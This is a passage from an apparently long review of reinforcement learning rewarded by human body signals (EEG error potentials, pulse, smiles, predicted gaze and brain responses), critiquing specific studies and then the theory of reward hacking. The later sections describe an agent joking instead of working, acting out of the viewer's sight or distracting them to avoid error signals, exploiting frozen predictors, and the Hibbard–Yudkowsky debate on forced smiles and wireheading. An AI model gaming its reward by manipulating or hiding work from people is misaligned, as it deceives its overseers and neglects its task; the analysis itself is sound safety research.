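If the program played the recordings in a fixed order, whatever the arm did, a good movement would be as likely as a bad one to get a recording of an error. Both would earn the same reward on average, so the arm could not learn from the EEG which movement was better.

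Suppose instead that the program picked an error recording whenever the arm moved badly. A rule would first have to classify each movement as good or bad. If the decoder's error probability p averages 0.7 for error recordings and 0.3 for the others, the reward 0.5 − p averages −0.2 for movements classified as bad and +0.2 for those classified as good. The arm would be learning from the rule's classifications, with noise added by the EEG. It should do better than with the sparse reward but worse than with a noise-free dense reward, as happened in July.

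Kim's team do not explain how they matched EEG recordings to movements. They described the recordings as "time-aligned" in July and "streamed sequentially" in November. Without a matching rule, it is hard to see how the EEG could raise the success rate from 0 to 0.39, except by making the arm explore more. The team could test this by training an arm on the same recordings in random order. If that arm did just as well, the people's judgements would not explain the improvement.

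With a matching rule, the study would still show that an arm can learn from a dense reward made noisy by an EEG decoder, which is useful to know before running live sessions. But it would not show that a person's brain signals can supply the information needed for that reward.

The noise may also be milder than in real use. Kim's decoders were typically right 70% to 90% of the time for people whose data they had not trained on, while Ehrlich and Cheng's decoding accuracy for the robot averaged only 69%. Kim's two-second windows include the viewer's whole response to the coloured frame, which may have helped the decoders. Each person watched only 500 head turns, so a run of 150,000 steps would use each recording about 300 times.

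#### Two different best weights

In July, the arm did best with the largest feedback weight the team tried, 0.7, and made only slow progress at 0.1. In November, Kim and colleagues tried five weights and trained for 250,000 steps:

| Feedback weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The longer training in November is a more likely explanation for the difference than the change in reward formula. After that training, the arm sometimes succeeded without any EEG, so the extra signal could help less and its noise could hurt more. The formulas, 1 − p in July and 0.5 − p in November, probably do not explain the difference because they differ only by a constant. A constant does not matter when all runs have the same length, and the July runs seem to have lasted 1,000 steps each.

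Chance may also have affected the results. The success rates in November had standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45. Even with 60 runs for each weight, the standard error would be about 0.06, so the results do not establish that 0.3 is better than 0.1 or 0.2. A designer could not safely copy the best weight from either study.

Kim's team suggest that the arm became more cautious at a weight of 0.5, because it had fewer collisions as well as fewer successes. The average number of collisions fell from 2.54 to 1.86, but the standard deviations were about 9 and 15, so the drop could also be due to chance.

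### Recordings of the events people watched

Santaniello and colleagues avoided the matching problem in their July 2026 study. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a block and move it to a goal, using the group's earlier fNIRS recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the same kind of arm. Each record contains the arm's position, its action, the reward and the person's brain signal at that moment. The new arm learned directly from these records, so every brain signal was paired with the action it was used to evaluate.

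The arm started from scratch, learned from the records and then went back to practising by itself. For comparison, the researchers gave another arm the same records without the brain signals. This is a better control than Xu's because it rules out the extra examples alone as the cause of the improvement.

The decoder's output could change three quantities:

- the reward for an action;
- the priority of a record, which determines how often the arm learns from it;
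- the action value, the arm's estimate of the return from an action.

The formula was the same in each case:

n = (x + c × μ) × β

Here x is the original quantity, c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the average of x for the class the decoder outputs ("optimal" or "not optimal"), and β is an adjustable weight.

Changing the action values helped most, and changing all three quantities did about as well. Changing the priorities helped a little, and changing the reward had almost no effect. Santaniello's team think action values work best because they influence the arm's choices most directly.

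Another possible reason is that, under this formula, the decoder's report changes rewards far less than action values. Suppose the average action value is −4 for good actions and −8 for bad ones, the decoder's confidence is 0.7 and β is 1. An action with an original value of −6 then gets −8.8 if the decoder reports a good action and −11.6 if it reports a bad one, a difference of 2.8. But if the task gives almost every step the same reward until the block reaches the goal, the average rewards for good and bad actions might be −0.98 and −1. The decoder's report would then change the reward by only 0.014. The experiment therefore does not show that applying human feedback to rewards is the wrong approach in general. The team consider their result consistent with Kim's July study, although Kim's arm improved greatly when only its reward changed.

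The brain signals helped most at the start of training. They still helped a little if the arm first received them when it was succeeding 20% of the time, but not if it first received them later. The arm also learned faster from the signals of people who had watched the robot than from those of people who had controlled it. About half the actions in the watched runs were good, while the people controlling the robot were beginners and often failed.

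#### The test with added noise

To check whether the brain signals caused the improvement, the researchers flipped a growing share of the decoder's outputs. As they flipped more, performance fell in the arm with changed action values but stayed about the same in the arm with changed rewards. This is good evidence that the decoder's accuracy mattered.

However, some of the improvement may have come from the formula itself, which may help a little even when the labels are random. Flipping half of a two-way decoder's outputs makes them no better than coin tosses. In the watching condition, this reduced the arm's performance to about that of an arm with a three-way decoder, and the arm with the three-way decoder still beat the comparison arm in most tests.

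A more serious problem is that the team trained each decoder on "all available participant data", apparently including the recordings that the decoder later labelled for the arm. A decoder can partly memorise its training data. If it repeats a memorised label, the information comes from the near-optimal policy that produced the label, and the brain signal only identifies the recording.

The team report F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72 for the two-way decoders. These match the scores in the group's earlier dataset study for people already in the training data, but the scores for new people in that study were 0.53 and 0.54. If F1 is treated as accuracy, flipping about 41% of the outputs would lower the score from 0.72 to 0.54. The noise test therefore suggests that most of the benefit would disappear for a new user without calibration. The researchers could check this directly by leaving one person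 out of the decoder's training data and training the arm on that person's recordings.

The decoder used four-second windows, which are shorter than the delay in blood flow, so a window may mostly show the response to earlier actions. This did little harm in the watched runs because bad behaviour continued until the end. If a robot alternated between good and bad behaviour, its actions would often get the wrong label.

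### Limits of replay

Recorded reactions can provide rewards only for events that viewers saw. Xu's maze is small enough for viewers to see most of the possible moves, so recorded labels can cover nearly everything the agent might do. An arm that moves freely will almost never repeat a recorded movement exactly, so training it requires either a model that generalises from the recordings or a matching rule like the one Kim's study may have used.

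Recordings also contain a fixed proportion of errors. Ehrlich and Cheng's robot made mistakes on about 35% of trials throughout, while a learning agent makes many at first and few later. Because rare errors tend to produce larger brain responses, replay may make the signal too strong early in training and too weak later. Researchers could make replay more realistic by using Ehrlich and Cheng's blocks with 50% errors while the agent still performs poorly and those with 20% once it has improved.

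An agent cannot influence a person in a recording. It can learn to exploit a decoder's systematic errors, but it cannot discover that a joke or a friendly gesture would produce a better reaction than good work, because the reactions were recorded before it acted. Replay experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether an agent with a live viewer would learn to seek better reactions in this way.

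## Experiments with models that predict the body's reaction

Researchers can use recorded reactions to train a network that predicts how a person would react to a new scene. They then freeze the network's parameters and use its predictions to reward an agent. Unlike a decoder, the network takes the scene as input and outputs the signal a person would probably have shown, so it can supply a reward at each of a million steps with nobody present.

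### Pulse and sweat as signs of arousal

McDuff and Kapoor (2018) based the reward in *Visceral Machines* on the pulse of people driving in a simulator. When a person senses danger, the sympathetic nervous system speeds up the heart, opens the sweat glands and diverts blood from the skin and fingers to the muscles and vital organs. An optical sensor on a finger measures how much blood arrives with each heartbeat. This amount, called the pulse amplitude, shrinks when a person is startled or anxious, while skin conductance rises because damp skin carries electricity better.

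Both signals measure arousal (how strongly the body is preparing for action) rather than approval. A passenger's pulse amplitude may shrink from terror or excitement. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training large AI models on brain signals, also suggests recording heart rate and skin conductance. It lists well-being, surprise, stress, attention, conflict and mental effort among the states that such measures might reveal. A designer who uses arousal as a penalty has to assume that it mostly means something bad, which is more reasonable when an agent is learning to drive than when it is learning to tell jokes.

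Both signals are also much slower than EEG. Pulse amplitude updates only once per heartbeat, about once a second, and skin conductance usually takes one to three seconds to start rising. In one of McDuff and Kapoor's recordings, the pulse wave narrowed for about 15 seconds around a collision, starting before the car hit the wall. A signal like this can show that a stretch of driving was dangerous, but not which steering movement caused the danger.

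### Rewarding a car for a calm pulse

Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit of a simulated maze of walls and ramps. McDuff and Kapoor matched each driver's pulse amplitude, scaled from 0 to 1, with what the driver could see on the screen. They trained an eight-layer network to predict the amplitude from a single small greyscale image. The network predicted low amplitudes, which indicate high stress, close to walls and in tight turns.

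A simulated car then learned to drive through the maze with this reward:

total reward = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward from the task, weighted by λ, and r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude, weighted by 1 − λ. Suppose driving fast beside a wall earns 1.0 for speed and has a predicted amplitude of 0.3, while driving more slowly in the open earns 0.6 and has a predicted amplitude of 0.8. With λ at 1, driving beside the wall earns the higher total reward. With λ at 0.25, it earns 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, and driving in the open earns 0.75.

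The researchers tried three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the drive and carried a 10-point penalty. In all three tasks, cars learned faster with a mixture of the two rewards than with either alone, and a λ of around 0.25 worked best. Drives also lengthened sooner, which McDuff and Kapoor take as a sign of fewer collisions. Length is an imperfect measure of safety, because a slow car also takes longer to hit something. When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by barely moving. The predictor was probably accurate in rating a nearly stationary car as calming, but the researchers also wanted the car to perform its task.

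In another test on the speed task, the predicted pulse made up the whole reward on the first drive, half of it on the second and a tenth of it by the tenth. These cars had longer drives than cars with a constant λ of 0.25. The predicted reaction may therefore be most useful at the start, when a car has not yet learned to avoid walls.

Part of the benefit may come from the offset problem. The predicted amplitude is never negative, so a car that crashes loses the positive rewards it would have collected later. A constant reward of 0.5 per step would also discourage crashing. However, McDuff and Kapoor compared the pulse reward with a reward for distance from the nearest wall, which also lies between 0 and 1, and the pulse reward worked better. The offset is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the two rewards may have had different averages.

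It is less certain that the reward reflected anybody's pulse. The published training results use the network fitted to one driver. Its typical error on new images from that driver was 0.189, against 0.339 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. The network fitted to all four drivers did better than a constant answer of 0.5, with an error of 0.115 against about 0.15. The researchers report similar training results with the other drivers' networks. They could have tested the pulse's contribution by training a network on the same images with the pulse recordings shuffled.

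### Predicted smiles and exploration

The same researchers later tried a reward for pleasant reactions in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019). They asked five drivers to explore a simulated maze for about 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed them. OpenFace, also used by Cui's team, estimated the probability that the driver was smiling in each frame. A network then learned to predict this probability from the driver's view of the maze. The researchers expected smiles to indicate the enjoyment that goes with curiosity, and therefore places worth exploring.

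The car had already learned to steer by imitating a human driver, and its network gave a probability to each of five steering angles. The researchers added six times the smile predicted for the view in each direction to that direction's probability, and the car took the direction with the highest total. A predicted smile that was 0.1 higher could therefore offset a probability that was 0.6 lower. The car did not learn from the smiles by reinforcement learning, because that would have taken too many drives.

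Each method drove for 2,000 seconds at the same speed, restarting at a random place after every collision.

| How the car chose its direction | Average drive | New area per drive | New area per second | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8 s | 108 m² | 14.2 m² | 230 |
| Imitation only | 53 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 88 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 80 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

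Predicted smiles increased the area covered per drive by 46%, but only because the drives were longer. Per second, the car covered slightly less new ground than with imitation alone. Smiles compare more favourably with pulse, since the car guided by pulse was about as safe but went over the same ground more often.

The safety gain is uncertain too. If collisions are independent, a gap as large as that between 38 and 27 collisions would occur by chance about one time in five. Zadok and colleagues also chose the weight by trying different values in this same experiment, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is.

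They then used the images from each car to train networks for other tasks, such as estimating depth. To label the parts of a scene equally well, a network needed about half as many drives from the smile-guided car as from the imitation-only car. The smile-guided drives were about 1.5 times as long, so this was only about a quarter less driving time.

Nobody checked what the drivers were smiling at. The students in Hoque's study smiled at a broken web form, so a driver might also smile at a near miss, and the predictor would then reward near misses.

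### Brain responses to sudden braking

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, applied the design to EEG. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality with a steering wheel and pedals while wearing 64 electrodes. They analysed data from only 20, because the other 12 had motion sickness or did not engage enough with the task. In the main scenario, drivers followed a car that braked without warning every four to seven seconds, and the researchers told them another car was close behind. In a second scenario, drivers had to turn left across traffic that would not give way.

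The drivers' EEG showed a rise 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car in front braked. This rise is the P300, a wave linked to surprise and attention. It was much larger when people had to brake themselves than when a computer braked for them, and it tended to peak later when they were slower to react.

Zhuang's team divided the braking events into two equal groups, with strong and weak responses, and trained a small network to tell them apart from images of the road. It was right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three larger standard networks managed 79% to 81%. The researchers then trained a simulated car with a reward that had four parts:

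- minus the predicted probability of a strong brain response;
- minus 100 for a collision;
- a small penalty for standing almost still;
- a reward for keeping a good distance from the car in front.

The penalty for standing still discourages the behaviour that McDuff and Kapoor found when the reward was almost entirely for calm. The prediction can subtract at most one point per step, far less than a collision does, but the car receives it at every step, so it can signal danger before an accident.

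The table shows the driving score, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions. The number after each ± is the spread over five training runs.

| Training method | Sudden braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reward learned from 2,000 pairwise choices | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
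| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

For the braking task, the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The evidence for an advantage over pairwise choices is much weaker. The differences are 13 points in one scenario and 8 in the other, each only about 0.6 standard errors, so a few more training runs could reverse the order.

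One of the published spreads also appears to be a mistake. The paper gives the share of the braking route completed as 85 ± 43, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five scores with a mean of 85 can have a standard deviation of at most 33.5, which occurs when four are 100 and one is 25. If the other spreads contain similar errors, the comparisons above could be stronger or weaker than they look.

Three people made the pairwise choices by comparing two-second clips, which took about ten hours in total. Zhuang and colleagues present EEG as a way to avoid such time-consuming labelling. But 20 people each did four braking sessions of about six minutes, or eight hours in total, not counting the left turns, the fitting of electrodes and the 12 people whose data the team could not use. EEG would save time only if designers could use one predictor for many tasks, and the team say theirs is specific to its scenario.

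The P300 also does not show disapproval. In this experiment it followed another car's braking, and nobody was judging a self-driving car. An error-related potential, by contrast, follows a perceived mistake. The penalty works here because a car should usually have avoided a road scene that demands sudden effort from a driver. It would be less suitable for tasks where good work is surprising or demanding to watch. The response was also much smaller when the computer did the braking, so the predictor describes drivers better than it describes passengers, and a self-driving car would carry passengers.

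A hand-written penalty might have worked equally well. The researchers already calculated the time left before a collision and trained the car's network to estimate it. Replacing the predicted brain response with a penalty based on that time would show whether the EEG added anything beyond a warning that the car in front was too close.

### Predicted gaze and language models

Researchers have also used predicted reactions to train language models. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people choosing the better of two answers. A reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. This explicit feedback does not show which words mattered. Eye movements might, because people look longer at words that take more effort to process.

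*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used two frozen networks to predict how long a reader would look at each word. It gave these predictions to a reward model as additional inputs and continued to train the model on people's choices between answers. Gaze was therefore an input to the reward model rather than a reward itself, and a long predicted look could count for or against an answer. On one collection of conversations, the reward model based on Llama 3 8B picked the preferred answer 71.5% of the time with the best set of gaze inputs, compared with 65.5% without gaze. On another, its accuracy rose from 53.3% to 62.4%, though the model without gaze did little better there than guessing, which gives 50%.

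The gaze predictor receives the same text as the reward model, so it can't add information about the reader. It can only supply features that a small reward model has failed to learn by itself, and these may have little to do with people's reactions to an answer. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of answers while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked slightly longer at each word of the rejected answers, with an effect size of 0.20. One of the two predictors from the earlier study gave an effect of only 0.12 for the same texts. For answers on which all the readers agreed, the effect rose to 0.26 in people but fell to 0.09 in the predictor, which was too small to be significant.

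Reading time also correlated with word length (0.43). Giving a reward model each word's length instead of the predicted gaze would be an easy way to find out how much of the improvement comes from human attention.

The meaning of a long look also varies. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between two AI-generated images. The participants looked longer at the image they chose, the opposite of what readers did with answers. A program could predict the choice from gaze 68% of the time, even without knowing where the person looked last. The program used real eye movements, so it had information that was not in the images.

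Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, went on to the next stage and used predicted gaze in the reinforcement learning of the language models themselves. In one of their methods, the gaze predictor divides the reward for an answer, R, among its words:

rᵢ = R × exp(tᵢ) / Σ exp(tⱼ)

Here tᵢ is the predicted reading time for word i. If an answer earns 1 point and has three words with predicted times of 1, 0 and 0, the first word receives 0.58 and the others 0.21 each. The total stays the same, so the language model can't raise its reward for an answer by using words that readers look at for longer.

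With this method, training leveled off after 22 steps instead of 41 for one language model, and after 31 instead of 53 for another. The final quality was about the same. To check that the models had not just learned to exploit their own reward, the researchers scored them with a different reward model that was not used in training. They did not compare gaze with an equal division of the reward among all words. They cite earlier work that also sped up training by dividing the reward according to the reward model's own attention, so some of the gain may come from dividing the reward among words rather than from using gaze to do it.

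The most recent study in this line, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), builds on the fact that readers take in nearby words as well as the one they are looking at, especially words to the right. The researchers spread each predicted reading time over neighbouring words and had the model learn how far to spread it. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 74.7% for one reward model and from 69.2% to 74.8% for another. For the second model, spreading the times equally in both directions gave 74.2%, so most of the gain came from smoothing and little from imitating the lopsided attention of human readers. On one of the three datasets, the learned spread was wider to the left than to the right.

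*AlEYEgnment* (2025) extended the idea to grammar, and *EyeMulator* (2025) extended it to programming, using the gaze of 27 programmers. The three studies of predicted gaze in reward models all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger reward models may already have learned what the gaze predictor supplies.

Even when a much larger model predicts bodily reactions accurately, its predictions may be a poor measure of what people value. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) presents TRIBE v2, which was trained on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people and predicts such scans from video, sound and text. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (2026) tests whether these predictions are better for judging how memorable a video is than the video features from which TRIBE computes them.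 If they are not, predicting the brain's response adds nothing to this judgment. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports that the overall strength of the predicted response does not identify the moments that viewers replay.

### Influence without an audience

An agent that trains with a predictor, like one that trains on replayed recordings, has no person to influence. It therefore has no incentive to change a particular person's reactions while the predictor stays frozen.

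The agent can still earn reward by creating scenes that the predictor scores highly. If people in the recordings smiled at a dancing robot, a cleaning robot rewarded for predicted smiles may learn to dance, even in an empty room. It would also dance for its owner, and the predictor would be right that the owner smiles, but the robot would not be cleaning the floor.

Research on images shows that a program can search for such scenes directly. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image in whatever way most increases a network's predicted brain response. *NeuroVolve* (2025) uses a similar process to create images for individual people, guided by a brain response that the user specifies. Both methods are meant to find images that would affect a real brain, and no one has to look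 at the images during the search. Freezing a predictor therefore doesn't prevent a program from learning how to influence people in general.

The same kind of search also favours actions that the predictor rates too highly. Suppose a car can choose among 100 manoeuvres that would all leave a passenger equally calm, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.115, the typical error of McDuff and Kapoor's combined network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the manoeuvre with the highest prediction will look about 0.29 calmer than it is, on average. If a few of the manoeuvres are frightening, the car may choose one that the predictor wrongly rates as calm. Accuracy on ordinary driving is a poor measure of this risk, because the agent tends to choose manoeuvres whose predictions are too favourable. The agent can also reach situations that no human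 driver recorded, where the errors may be much larger.

A frozen predictor repeats its mistake every time, even on a bad manoeuvre that a live viewer could react to. Galliamov's check with a separate reward model can reveal some of this exploitation, but two models with similar training data may make the same errors. A stronger test would record new people as they ride with the trained car and compare their reactions with the predictions. None of the three driving studies did this. If predicted calm rose during training while the passengers' measured calm did not, the car would be exploiting the predictor. The researchers could then correct the predictor with the new recordings. If they did so regularly, however, people's reactions to the car would again shape its future rewards, and the incentive to influence those people could return.

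## Theory of the incentive to elicit favourable reactions

An agent rewarded for a live viewer's favourable reactions gains from anything that causes them. Doing the task well may make the viewer smile, but a joke may do so more often. If so, an agent that learns by trial and error will tend to end up joking. It only has to try both and repeat whichever earns more reward, which doesn't require understanding people or planning to deceive them.

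### A robot that jokes while it fails

Suppose the can-sorting robot has a speaker and can either sort properly or tell jokes while dropping everything into the wrong bin. Its viewer smiles on 60% of steps when it sorts and 80% when it jokes. If each smile earns 1 point, sorting earns an average of 0.6 points per step and joking earns 0.8. Over an unlimited run with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 6 for sorting and 8 for joking.

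These figures are for a decoder that recognises every smile correctly. A worse decoder brings the two averages closer together, so the robot needs more reactions to learn that joking brings more reward. The last column shows how many reactions to each way of working are needed to separate the averages by three standard errors.

| Decoder | Sorting | Joking | Reactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.60 | 0.80 | 90 |
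| Detects 90% of smiles and wrongly reports one on 10% of other faces | 0.58 | 0.74 | 154 |
| Detects 75% of smiles and wrongly reports one on 25% of other faces | 0.55 | 0.65 | 428 |

A better decoder therefore makes this robot learn the wrong behaviour sooner. The decoder reads the person's expression correctly, but the expression does not accurately reflect how well the work was done, so the problem is separate from noise.

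Tests of the decoder before training could easily miss the problem. Suppose that when the robot can't yet joke, viewers smile after 60% of successes and 20% of failures, and half of all attempts succeed. A smile then means a 75% chance of success, and a reaction mapping fitted to those recordings is correct. Once the robot jokes its way to smiles on 80% of steps while failing on every one, a smile no longer indicates success.

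If the robot could joke and sort at the same time, and this made people smile on 90% of steps, doing both would earn the most reward and the incentive would do no harm. The incentive becomes a problem when joking takes time away from sorting, or when people find the robot's failures funny.

### Avoiding signs of error

An agent penalised for ErrPs gains by preventing them. Suppose it loses 1 point whenever a decoder with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 reports an ErrP. A careful agent that errs on 10% of steps loses 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 points per step. An agent that works where the viewer can't see the result triggers only false alarms and loses 0.2 points per step, however many mistakes it makes.

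Distraction could have the same effect. Harder mental arithmetic led to smaller ErrPs in the experiment by John and colleagues, so a robot might get more reward by asking its viewer questions while it works. Systems that give a positive reward whenever there is no ErrP are especially vulnerable, because the agent would receive full reward from a viewer who had fallen asleep, whereas a robot rewarded for smiles would receive none.

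An agent could also fail so predictably that its mistakes surprise nobody. If a viewer came to expect failure and sensitivity fell to 0.2, an agent that always failed would lose 0.2 points per step, less than the careful agent. If the viewer took 50 steps at the original sensitivity to get used to the failures, the failing agent would lose 0.54 points more than the careful agent on each of those steps, and 0.06 points less on each later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted early loss is 21.3 points and the discounted later gain only 3.6. With 0.999, the loss is 26.3 and the gain 57.1, so only an agent that gives great weight to the distant future would benefit.

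The evidence makes this less likely than hiding mistakes. ErrPs shrank but did not disappear when machines erred on half of all trials, and Zander's participants still produced useful signals after hundreds of cursor jumps.

### The dispute over Hibbard's proposal

The debate about this incentive began with Hibbard (2001), who argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were too ambiguous to control a machine more intelligent than people. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to give such machines emotions instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability permanently into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement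 when they were not. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as rewards.

Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

In 2003, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on a public mailing list that a machine could satisfy this reward with a euphoria drug, or with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine's model of the world would link happiness to family, food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness to loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, who starts by simply liking warmth and milk and develops much richer values about its mother. He also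 pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any concrete definition of values. This is a fair point about the argument's scope, but it doesn't show that any particular definition is safe.

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in 2006, in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. If a superintelligent machine had Hibbard's recogniser built in, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" He compared the recogniser to a neural network in a well-known story that may not be true. In the story, the US Army trained the network to find camouflaged tanks, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days.

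In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a person and would not mistake tiny smiley faces for human ones. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

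The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the two abilities can belong to different parts of the system. In the 2001 design, a fixed recogniser supplies the reward while the rest of the machine keeps learning, so the machine could learn that a smiley face is not a person and still receive reward for making smiley faces.

Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the difficulty applied to learning from labelled examples in general. While the machine is weak, it can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody labels such a case as "not a smile". Once it can, the faces it has made outnumber the people frowning at it. A week later, he distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any program can detect that a smiley face and a human smile are different images. Whether it classifies both as "smile" depends on which rule it has learned, and the rules "a living person's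 smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" give the same answers on training photographs that contain only people.

By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 paper, he had proposed two learning processes. The first learns to recognise happiness and is reinforced when people agree with its judgements. The second learns to act to produce the happiness that the first recognises. On 7 June, Hibbard rejected the fixed recogniser, though he was still not sure that it would inevitably fail. Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same flaw, because the machine could make tiny loudspeakers that played "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard answered on 15 June that people broadly agree on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine reinforced for agreeing with them would learn their categories.

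Both were partly right. If people keep labelling new cases, the recogniser can learn to reject fakes that nobody foresaw, which a fixed recogniser can't do. But the machine can then gain by eliciting another reaction, the labellers' agreement.

Yudkowsky repeated the argument about classification in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008). He also objected that even if the machine learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles, it could still produce them by force, for example by wiring a person's face into a permanent smile.

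Hibbard remained optimistic about recognition. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, from April 2012, he called it "overly pessimistic" to doubt that machines could learn human values, since people learn one another's values through long acquaintance. That September, in a short note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he admitted that the AI would increase its reinforcement by modifying people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still called it an error to claim that the AI would make tiny smiling faces, but said his admission had made the matter moot.

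Some later accounts do not clearly distinguish between a machine that makes imitations of happy people and one that changes real people. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, predicts that Hibbard's machine would mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that imitate happiness, and adds in a footnote that Hibbard "has since acknowledged this flaw". The flaw in Hibbard's note, however, concerns real people whom the machine has changed.

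### Fake smiles and forced smiles

A can in the right bin leads to a reward through a chain of causes. The viewer sees the can, approves, feels pleased and smiles. The camera records the smile, and the recogniser reports it. An agent can gain reward by acting on any link in this chain.

Smiley faces and animatronic figures act near the end of the process that produces the reward, by exploiting a recogniser that accepts fakes. A recogniser that rejected them would remove the gain. The joking robot acts earlier, by changing the viewer's mood. Its viewer really is smiling, so no improvement in recognising smiles can help.

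The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the example of forced smiles well known. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine with the final goal "Make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. A smile detector would be correct to count these, since they are on human faces. A happiness detector would reject them, but the machine could then act one step earlier in the chain of causes that leads to a smile. *Superintelligence 12*, a study guide to the book, mentions changes to neurochemicals as well as to muscles.

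In an account of Bostrom's example for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher suggests that programmers who give an AI the goal of making people smile might picture it telling funny jokes. Jokes would be the harmless solution for Bostrom's machine, but they would already be a failure for a robot that is supposed to sort rubbish, and telling them requires no control over anyone's nerves.

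Soares explains why blocking one method at a time is unreliable. Designers could require the smiles to come from real people, then forbid drugs, but the system would still seek the largest number of smiles and would move on to the nearest method they had not forbidden. He imagines ranking outcomes by how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how large those objects are and how much they matter morally. In all past experience, apparently happy objects were about two metres tall and mattered morally. A goal that counts only the objects does not favour keeping the other two properties, and small objects that don't matter morally are easier to make in large numbers.

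How far a system goes to elicit favourable reactions depends on what it can do and how widely it searches. A sorting robot with two grippers and a speaker can't paralyse a person's face, but it may well discover by chance that telling a joke makes people smile.

### Formal results

Several researchers have stated the argument mathematically. According to Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that agents with human-designed goals will change their surroundings to get high scores without doing what the designers intended, and Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that agents will alter their own observations for the same reason.

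Everitt and Hutter give a compact version in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). ("Wireheading" means gaining reward by interfering with the reward signal.) They write the utility of a reward-maximising agent in state s as

u(s) = dₛ(u′(s))

Here u′(s) is the reward in state s before any distortion, and dₛ is the distortion in that state. If the agent can reach a state in which dₛ turns every number into 1, it gets the highest possible utility there, whatever u′(s) is. Everitt and Hutter have in mind an agent that deceives its own senses, but the formula also fits Bostrom's example if dₛ represents what the machine has done to people's faces.

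To address self-deception, Hibbard defined utility over the agent's model of the world, which the agent learns from its actions as well as its observations. If the agent taped a photograph of a smiling viewer over its camera, its model would then include the fact that the camera no longer shows the viewer. Everitt and Hutter reply that this protection depends on the utility function, since some functions reward self-deception directly. In the sorting task, an agent that values "smiles in the world" gains nothing from the photograph but still gains from telling jokes, while an agent that values "cans in the right bin" gains from neither.

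An agent can't tell from its rewards alone whether a viewer wants it to do its task or to be entertaining. Suppose one viewer wants sorted cans and merely finds the robot's jokes funny, while another wants to be entertained and doesn't care about cans. Both smile on 60% of sorting steps and 80% of joking steps, so the robot receives identical data from both. If it jokes with probability p, it makes the wrong choice with probability p for the first viewer and 1 − p for the second, so its chance of being wrong is at least 0.5 for one of them. This is a small instance of the theorem on corrupted rewards by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues.

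#### People whose values can change

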